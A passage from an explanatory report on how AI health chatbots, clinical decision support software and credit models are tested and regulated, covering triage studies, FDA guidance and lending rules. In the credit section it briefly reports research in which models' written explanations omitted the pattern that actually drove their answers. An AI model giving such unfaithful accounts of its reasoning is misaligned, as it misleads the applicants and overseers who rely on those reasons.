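Those 64 responses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from four cases covering only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the chatbot called the patient's raised carbon dioxide an early sign of poor ventilation but said it did not prove immediate respiratory failure. The team later tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis,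 and all 128 responses were correct. Pooling the two sets would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates the risk to users, because the team did not choose the cases to match the emergencies that users bring to the tool.

One of the journal's reviewers made a similar point in the *Peer Review File* (2026), adding that 960 responses overstate the amount of testing if most of the variations do not affect the output. The authors conceded that the small number of emergencies limits precision, but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could seriously harm patients.

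### Details that changed the advice

Of the four varied details, only the remarks from friends or family had a statistically significant effect. In edge cases, the advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a remark and in 32 of 240 with one. The paper's abstract describes remarks that played symptoms down, but some remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts in total were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

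Obstacles to care, race and sex had no significant effect, but this is poor evidence of fairness. The tool under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, and the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, it under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time, so the test can neither establish a bias nor rule one out.

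Adding medical findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, largely because over-triage of non-urgent cases fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. Most people asking from home have no laboratory results to type in, so the 95.3% rate is more relevant to them.

### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. One test case was a 27-year-old who described suicidal thoughts and mentioned a possible method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

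To check this, the team wrote five more scenarios, bringing the total to seven, each in two versions. The banner appeared for only 4 of these 14 cases and in none of the 160 responses to the other 10. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses to a patient with no method in mind, but for only one of the six cases that mentioned a method.

Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern inverted relative to clinical severity, but in their reply to the reviewers they also wrote that they had found no systematic relationship with either severity or medical findings. The second description fits better, given how few scenarios there were. In the first case, adding normal results removed the banner, but for the patient with no method in mind, adding findings raised its appearances from 7 of 16 to 16 of 16. Erratic behaviour alone is bad in a safeguard, and a developer could have found it by resending a few messages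 with irrelevant details added.

### Did the format cause the failures?

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and was still improving the tool while only a limited number of people had access.

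Before publication, two reviewers had raised related doubts. They said that real users do not write like clinicians and do not have to accept a single letter as an answer. The authors replied that a fixed set of answers makes responses comparable, and that complete, well-organised cases probably make the task easier than it is in real use. They acknowledged the forced choice as a limitation and said they had not tried other prompt wordings.

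There is good evidence that chatbots can do worse in real use than in tests. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a British trial in which 1,298 adults received medical scenarios and used either a chatbot or a source of their choice. When researchers typed in the full scenarios, the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions and recommended the right course of action 56% of the time. When participants described the scenarios themselves, the figures fell to 34% and 44%, no better than for people using a search engine. Participants often left out information the chatbot needed. But the trial does not show whether requiring a chatbot to answer with a single letter changes its advice.

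Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, contained one experiment, and a revision added a second with partly opposite results.

The first experiment gave five models 17 new scenarios, which AI models had written under a physician's direction. The models were right 63.6% of the time with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% of the time with patient-style messages and free answers. The team then ran ablations, changing one element at a time to isolate its effect. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in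 all 25 runs either way. No other single instruction, such as the ban on questions, had a comparable effect. Every model recognised ketoacidosis every time, but the new scenario described a much sicker patient than the original, so that result is weak evidence of how the models would handle the original case.

The team also ran the original symptom-only emergency prompts on two models in all 16 conditions. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. For ketoacidosis, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in all 8 responses when the prompt had no remark from a friend, but in only 1 of 8 when it had one. Such remarks can sway some models even in a clear emergency.

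In the second experiment, the researchers tested six models on the original 60 cases, using one condition for each case. They tried every combination of two kinds of wording and two kinds of answer. Two AI judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Accuracy, all cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
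| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy stayed within six points, but the under-triage rate tripled between the first row and the last. Free-text answers now made the models look less safe, reversing the earlier effect. The judges had placed all the free-text misses in the last row at "within 24 to 48 hours", but the paper describes them as advice to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges placed that advice at the next less urgent level. By a keyword count, 60% of the patient-style free-text answers depended on information the patient had not yet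 given.

The March version claimed that format, "not model capability", drives triage failure, but the revision withdraws that claim. The experiment shows that format affects the measured result. Because each format produced new answers, however, the experiment cannot distinguish a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region.

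Format also cannot explain the whole 52%. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on a tool for physicians. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, that tool under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies. In their own psychiatric test, Weilnhammer's team replaced the letter with a one-sentence recommendation, and the share of emergencies that the chatbots recognised rose only from 94.4% to 96.2%.

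Testers also cannot correct for answer format by subtracting a fixed amount, because its effect varies between models. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models. Requiring a letter answer lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 17 points but raised that of a larger model in the same family by 10. Inside the models, information about whether a case was an emergency was about equally detectable in both formats while they processed the description, and the clearest differences appeared when they selected an answer.

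The critique shows that 52% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would misdirect real patients, but it does not show that the tool is safe. The symptom-only asthma case was hard for the critics' six models in every format of the second experiment, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged it in 15 of 16 responses. The physician who audited the critics' results did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences, but Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such cases. An independent panel of emergency physicians could do more to settle this disagreement than another round of chatbot tests. The critique also leaves the crisis-banner finding unchallenged, because the critics tested models through programming interfaces and did not examine the banner.

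### Newer models and respiratory questions

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) avoids several of these problems. Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 respiratory questions, two-thirds of them from public patient inquiries, to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through the ordinary web interfaces. The models answered freely, and respiratory physicians marked the answers without knowing which model had written them, on a five-level scale that included same-day care. Fifty of the questions described high-risk situations that called for emergency care.

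| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Same clinical advice on both runs | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The high-risk figures are based on 4, 8 and 11 errors. With 50 questions, a measured rate of 8% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 3% to 19%. The difference from ChatGPT Health's 52% doesn't measure progress, because the questions, the scale and the answer format changed as well as the models.

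The last row comes from asking every question twice, in separate conversations some days apart. The physicians counted a difference only if it could change what a patient does. ChatGPT-5.5's advice differed on 9 of the 150 questions and Grok 4.1's on 23. Some of these differences may be run-to-run variation, and some may come from unannounced changes to the products between the two rounds, which the researchers had no way to detect. A model that gives the same dangerous advice twice counts as consistent, so this row does not measure safety.

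The results also need replication because *Large language models for late-life depression*, a similar benchmark with 90 responses per model, reports the same counts of major safety errors for its three models: 5, 9 and 15. Two of its three under-triage counts also match. This may be a coincidence.

### What a test must copy from real use

The most important omission from all these chatbot benchmarks is the second turn of the conversation. When a model in the respiratory study asked for more information, nobody replied. Tests that force a model to choose a letter score a guess it might have refined, while tests that allow a single free answer score an opening question as though it were the final advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask about a glucose reading and receive one. Scripted replies would keep the test repeatable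 but would not capture the omissions and misunderstandings seen in the British trial, so a developer would still need some sessions with real people.

The levels on the scale also have to match the choices a patient has. "Today" and "within two days" are different instructions to someone with ketoacidosis, and a scale that merges them can cause reasonable advice to be scored as a failure.

The mix of cases matters just as much. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of the 50 high-risk respiratory questions and over-triaged 8 of the other 100, a rate of 8% in both groups. If 1 in 100 users has an emergency, those rates would produce 8 under-triaged emergencies and about 790 needlessly urgent recommendations per 10,000 users. If 1 in 10 has an emergency, the numbers would be 80 and 720. A benchmark with equal numbers of easy and dangerous questions cannot show which outcome a company should expect, so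 its overall error rate is a poor guide to harm. The company would have to estimate the mix from its own users' conversations.

Even a realistic test of advice does not measure what people do with it. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* covers one study in which 53% of the people whom a tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The advice may have been right for some of them and wrong for others.

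A developer could still use a cheaper, artificial test by running the same forced-choice cases on every new version and investigating any jump in errors. But a jump might mean only that the new version handles lettered answers differently, as the Claude and Gemini models did, so the developer should repeat the failed cases with free answers before concluding that the advice has become worse.

To guide a decision, a test also needs a standard that the developer sets before seeing the results. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes a tool tested this way before deployment. The tool met its limit for over-triage but failed its limits for under-triage, which gave its developers a specific fault to fix. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do. Testing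 would then be a legal requirement for sale, though how it would work for chatbots depends partly on the US regulator's plans for generative AI devices. OpenAI released ChatGPT Health before its first independent test, and by July had announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT for medical records, as CBS News reported in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). The January test did not cover that later product.

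## Clinical decision support: what the US regulator exempts and what it may test

Unlike a consumer chatbot, clinical decision support software advises health professionals, who are supposed to check its output before acting on it. It ranges from simple warnings about drug interactions to language models that read a patient's notes and suggest a diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence before sale only if the software counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded much of this software from that category, provided that a professional can review the reasons for each recommendation.

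### Four criteria and one leniency

Software of this kind escapes the definition of a device only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. The FDA explained how it interprets them in the guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or streams of repeated measurements. It may use a single blood glucose result but not the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
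2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or with sources such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a single specific answer.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

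The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because clinicians have little time to review anything and time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Software that advises patients fails the third criterion, so the FDA regards it as a device. However, MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview.

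The leniency concerns tools that give a single recommendation, which still fail the third criterion and so are legally devices. But since January the FDA has not intended to enforce device requirements against such a tool if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other three criteria. This enforcement discretion, as lawyers call it, is less secure than an exemption because the FDA could withdraw it by issuing new guidance, whereas only Congress can change the statute.

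The FDA distinguishes between two products that read a radiologist's written report. The first turns the radiologist's findings into a draft summary and adds a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to revise and finalise. The FDA gives this as an example of a tool it will not review. The second reads the report on a head scan of a patient with a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug. FDA staff classed this one as a device in the March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), because it gives a specific treatment directive and the decision is urgent. Neither product analyses the scan itself. If the first one did, it would fail the first criterion and become subject to review too.

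### What the exemption leaves untested

None of the four criteria addresses whether the software gives the same answer each time it is run on the same findings. The summary tool could read the same findings twice and suggest pneumonia the first time and heart failure the second. The doctor sees only one of these answers, with reasons attached, and a language model can write plausible reasons for either. A doctor who reviews the basis for the recommendation may well catch a misread guideline, but won't learn from that review that another run would have produced a different diagnosis.

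In the StabilityBench tests, many correct answers to medical queries became incorrect after testers added loosely related facts. At the town hall, the FDA's Aneesh Deoras said that software built on a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also recommends, in non-binding guidance, that developers describe how they validated the software and what any clinical studies found.

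The FDA's leniency toward tools that give a single recommendation applies only when just one option is clinically appropriate, which gives developers one reason to run their own tests. If a tool names different antibiotics for the same patient on two runs, either it was wrong at least once or more than one option was reasonable and the leniency does not apply. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not defined how developers should decide when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. Running a few hundred old cases several times would be an inexpensive way to find where the tool gives conflicting answers, but developers are not required to do this.

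The exemption also affects what companies choose to build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies are reluctant to go first and are concentrating on administrative work and tools that follow established guidelines until the agency says what evidence it wants.

### Has the FDA cleared a generative AI device?

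On 25 June 2026 UpDoc, which makes a diabetes app, announced what it called the first FDA clearance of medical software that uses patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But after the FDA published its August discussion paper, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them enabled by generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* also found no sign that the FDA had authorised a generative AI device.

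The FDA's records resolve most of this conflict. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc (K253281) on 23 December 2025 for adults with type 2 diabetes. The clearance used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator.

A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by keypad, voice or chat. The software computes the next dose from the clinician's settings, and by default it changes a dose by at most 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The company did no clinical testing.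 Its documents mention a conversational "UpDoc Agent" but never a language model.

Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a law firm's newsletter, says that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. So the FDA has cleared a product that, by its maker's account, contains a language model, but it has not cleared one based on evidence about a language model's medical judgment. The spokesperson's statement makes sense if "generative AI-enabled device" means a device cleared on that kind of evidence. UpDoc is therefore a weak precedent for a tool whose model chooses the treatment.

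An agent that uses a fixed algorithm still needs behavioural testing. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the agent records 150, the algorithm will compute the wrong dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes usability studies and software tests across expected scenarios, but gives no error rate for spoken or typed entries. A paraphrase test would suit this well. Testers would say the same reading in twenty different ways and check whether the agent records the correct number each time.

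### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might evaluate such products. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for evidence in future applications. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Comments closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years, since the key guidance on AI devices came years after a similar FDA paper in 2019.

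The FDA's discussion paper sorts a device's functions on a grid. One axis is what the function does: it may give information without directing anyone, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports the agency's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Telling someone whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

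A developer cannot lower the risk by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. It also cannot rely on how a conversation begins, because the FDA would look at realistic conversations, in which general information can turn into advice. The same output may count as riskier when it goes to a patient, who is less able to judge it.

Covington notes that the FDA does not specify how much evidence it would require for each region of the grid, how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices, or which generative AI functions count as devices. A developer could therefore place the radiology summary tool on the grid and still not know whether to test it.

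### Ten elements of benchmarking

For products it does review, the FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. According to MedTech Dive, the agency reasons that there are too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. Medical schools have the same problem with students, and examine them on a selection of cases. A developer would begin with benchmarking, which means large-scale testing without patients. It would test the finished product, including its instructions, safety filters and interface, because a score for the underlying model alone is little evidence of how the device will perform.

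Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a developer would select according to the product's use and risk:

| Group | Element | What testers would probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Time to escalation, false reassurance, missed and needless escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Adversarial prompts, drift over a conversation, needless refusals |
| Safety | Uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
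| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, automation bias |
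| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, input order, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
| Agents only | Multi-step action | Safe planning, tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps |

The robustness element covers nearly every form of behavioural instability that researchers have measured in language models. For a tool that recommends an antibiotic, a tester could run 200 cases twice without changes, then once with the history reworded, once with the allergies listed last instead of first, and once at the end of a long conversation about other matters. The recommended drug might change in 4 cases between the identical runs, in 6 after the rewording, in 14 after the reordering and in 22 after the long conversation.

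The 6 changes after rewording are too close to the baseline of 4 to show an effect. The 22 changes after a long conversation almost certainly show an effect, and the developer might respond by having the tool start afresh for every patient. The baseline is also uncertain, because 4 changes in 200 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 5%. The tester would also have to read the changed answers to judge how serious they are, since switching between two equally good drugs does little harm, but switching to one the patient is allergic to could be fatal.

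The FDA proposes no maximum flip rate. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that developers would set their own pass criteria before testing. They could set lax limits, as they can under the EU's AI Act, though the FDA could question those limits during its review.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can miss problems that arise with real users, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation, in one of five forms. They run from the least demanding to the most:

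- retrospective evaluation, which runs the device on stored inputs from real patients;
- shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but the staff treating the patients do not see its output;
- standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients;
- clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's output on real cases;
- a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may assign them to groups at random.

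The agency would not ask for a prospective study of every product, and cheaper tests can be better at finding instability. In a prospective study each patient normally gets one answer, so the study can show whether patients did well but not whether the device would have repeated its advice. With stored cases or a shadow deployment, the developer can run every case five times at no risk to anyone. Actors can describe the same symptoms in different words to test whether the advice changes.

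Grading the answers is harder because many medical questions have more than one acceptable answer. The FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical practising clinician. It is also open to using a language model as the grader, provided the grader is independent of both the device's sponsor and the developer of the device's underlying model. Innolitics likes this idea because people could grade 1,000 reports and a model calibrated on those could grade the other 9,000. However, an independent grader can still be inaccurate. In the dispute over ChatGPT Health, part of the measured failure rate may have come from how AI judges fitted free-form answers to a fixed scale.

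### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once the device is on sale. In an alert, the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes three kinds of monitoring. A developer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. Or the developer could watch for drift, a gradual decline in performance as the patients, data or software change.

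Innolitics strongly favours the exchange, which its representative proposed at an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a model months before launch, costs money before the company has any revenue, and can't reveal every possible failure. Some of this is self-serving, since the firm's clients would save money, but the point about versions is sound because testing a model doesn't protect anyone once the supplier has replaced it.

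Monitoring finds problems only after patients have been exposed to them, and reviewing a small sample finds them slowly. Suppose a device produces 10,000 outputs a month and 1 in 500 is dangerous, or 20 a month. If clinicians review 100 random outputs a month, they have an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous ones in a given month (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). On average they would need about five and a half months to find the first, by which time the device would have produced about 110 dangerous outputs. If they reviewed 1,000 a month, they would have an 86% chance of finding one in the first month. Testing 1,500 representative cases before launch would have given a 95% chance of finding the problem before it reached any patient.

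So the exchange is reasonable for failures that are mild or that nobody could have foreseen, but poor for dangerous ones that a larger test would have caught. It also depends on the monitoring taking place. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose. She thinks suppliers are responsible for keeping their products working, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

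The FDA already permits something like the exchange in a pilot programme called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual pre-sale authorisation. Participants include Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Outside the pilot, earlier FDA guidance already let companies fill gaps in their evidence with data gathered after sale, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) by Adrienne Lenz, a device-regulation specialist. She writes that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

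### When the supplier updates the model

Many medical products run on a general-purpose model from another company, which may change it without consulting the device maker. The FDA treats this as a problem of change control and has not decided how to handle it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible requirements. The device maker might only have to record what it did in its own quality system for some changes, but would need the FDA's authorisation before putting others into use.

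The predetermined change control plan is a middle option. The device maker describes future changes in its original application, along with the tests each must pass, and can then make them without applying again. UpDoc's plan covers changes such as new insulin products, extra languages and new ways of entering data. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and pass all the software tests. None of the categories mentions replacing the language model. If UpDoc's supplier released a new model, the company would probably have to assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and apply for a new clearance if so.

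Hall Render notes that generative AI fits these plans poorly, because a developer can describe a new insulin product in advance but can hardly describe a model that doesn't exist yet. A plan could instead specify the test. After an update, the developer would rerun the benchmarks from the original application and compare the new results with the original ones, which should be done case by case and not only by average score.

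To do any of this, the developer has to know about the change, and suppliers do not always announce one. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that device makers rerun a test every night to catch unannounced changes. The test has to allow for normal variation between runs. If 2% of 200 test cases normally come out differently from the reference run, about 4 will differ on an ordinary night, and an alarm set to go off at 10 or more differences would do so by chance on fewer than 1 night in 100. If an update raised the rate to 6%, the alarm would go off on roughly three nights out of four. An alarm set to go off at a single difference would do so almost every night, and staff would soon ignore it.

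The FDA also raised the idea of a confidential file on the underlying model, which it calls a Foundation Model Device Master File. The developer would send the agency details of the model's design, training data, known failures and health-related test results, and would commit to giving notice of updates. Device makers with permission could then refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a maker of gel capsules giving the FDA trade secrets that a drug company using the capsules never learns.

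Filing would be voluntary and would not approve the model for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Hospitals couldn't read the file, so it would do little for them. The most useful part would probably be the commitment to announce updates, but a device maker with enough bargaining power can already ask for that in its contract.

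### Is "competency" the right thing to test?

Lenz objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Her more serious complaint is that the FDA does not explain how to write design requirements for a product whose output varies and whose model keeps changing. Manufacturers normally derive the criteria for passing a test from such requirements, for example that a thermometer must be accurate to a stated fraction of a degree. Lenz thinks the question of how to write them should come before any discussion of risk grids and test methods.

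An examiner who hears a medical student calculate one child's dose correctly can reasonably assume that the student could do the same sum if the question were worded differently. Paraphrase tests show that this assumption is unsafe for language models, at least on some tasks. A good score for "clinical knowledge" is therefore weak evidence that a tool will read a particular hospital's notes reliably, so developers need to test the specific task on inputs like those the tool will receive. The FDA's approach allows for such tests because it would judge the finished product against its intended use. But Innolitics reports that the agency is also considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products. If these became the main requirement, developers would have a strong incentive to tune their products to the benchmarks.

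### Europe's wider net

European law exempts less decision support from review than US law does. The FDA's examples of software that is not a device include tools that warn a professional about drug interactions. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a software function that uses a patient's data to detect interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted the same year, puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. An outside body generally has to assess products in these classes before sale, even if a doctor can review the reasons for the software's recommendations.

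A European developer of the radiology summary tool would therefore need an outside assessment that its American competitor can avoid. The AI Act's testing duty is also due to apply to such products from August 2028.

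## Credit decisions: reasons for refusal and the testing of lenders' models

A US lender can generally start using a credit model without any agency's approval, whereas many medical devices need FDA clearance first. The United States has no equivalent of the EU rules that will require developers of credit-scoring systems to test them from December 2027. The pressure to test comes from older law and bank supervision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give refused applicants accurate reasons. Banking regulators have also long expected banks to check the models they rely on, though in April 2026 they left language models out of their main guidance on how to do so.

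### The reasons in a refusal letter

A lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice, usually within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing "internal policies" or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

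With a traditional scorecard, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by simple arithmetic. The scorecard gives points for each fact about the applicant, and the total is the applicant's score. Under the commentary, the lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. If an applicant got 12 points for time in the job against an average of 30, and 20 points for existing debts against an average of 25, time in the job comes first on the list of reasons. Repeating the calculation gives the same list every time.

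A language model has no such table of points, and the reasons it gives can vary from run to run. Suppose a lender runs one file 20 times and the model recommends refusal every time, but gives a short employment history as the main reason in 11 runs and high debts in the other 9. The flip rate is zero, so the model would pass a test that checked only its decisions. But the main reason in the applicant's letter depends on which run the lender used. An applicant who is told that debts were the problem may spend a year paying them off and still be refused.

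The lender could treat the reason from the run that decided the case as the real one if the model's explanations reliably recorded how it reached its answers, but they may not. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman gave models example questions in which the right option was always "A". The models drifted towards "A" on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are long out of date, but a lender would still need evidence that its current model explains its decisions faithfully.

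As with the Colorado landlord's tool, a better check is to change the fact that the letter blames. Say the model refuses the original file in 95 of 100 runs. With the debts cut to the level of a typical approved borrower, it refuses in 40. With a longer employment history instead, it refuses in 93. Debt is then a principal reason and employment probably isn't, whatever the model wrote, since a fall from 95 to 93 is well within chance. (Facts can also matter in combination, so a thorough tester would change some of them in pairs.)

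The Act does not require this test, but it does require lenders to give accurate reasons. Applicants who don't get them can sue for their losses plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors, such as a computer malfunction, if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. An unstable explanation probably would not count as a malfunction. Even if it did, a lender that had never run a file twice would struggle to show that it had such procedures.

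The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, used to explain how these requirements applied to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving reasons. A 2023 circular warned them not to tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it was not the actual one. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) records the withdrawal of the second. The withdrawals are not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The circulars only interpreted the rule on notices, which remains in force. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but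 they no longer have the bureau's plain statement that using AI makes no difference.

### How banks check a model

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the standard method for testing banks' models in a document known as SR 11-7. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had trusted models that badly underestimated how closely losses would move together. SR 11-7 therefore called for "effective challenge" by people who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval.

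Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts. Validators examined whether the model's theory and data suited its purpose. They monitored it in use, for instance by comparing it with other models. They also compared its predictions with what happened, which is called outcome analysis. If a model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, the bank should expect about 100 defaults. The count would normally stay within about 20 of that, so chance would be a poor explanation for 140 defaults. But a recession could cause that many even if the model were sound, because it hits many borrowers at once.

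Outcome analysis leaves out refused applicants, because no one can observe whether they would have repaid the loan. Like average accuracy, it can also miss instability. A model that gave the same borrower a 3% risk on Monday and 7% on Tuesday could still predict the total number of defaults perfectly. This hardly mattered for conventional scoring models, which give the same output for the same data. For a language model, validators have to add repeated runs and paraphrase tests to the older methods.

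### The April 2026 guidance and its exclusion

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the two in detail.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
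| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general, broadly defined | Complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories |
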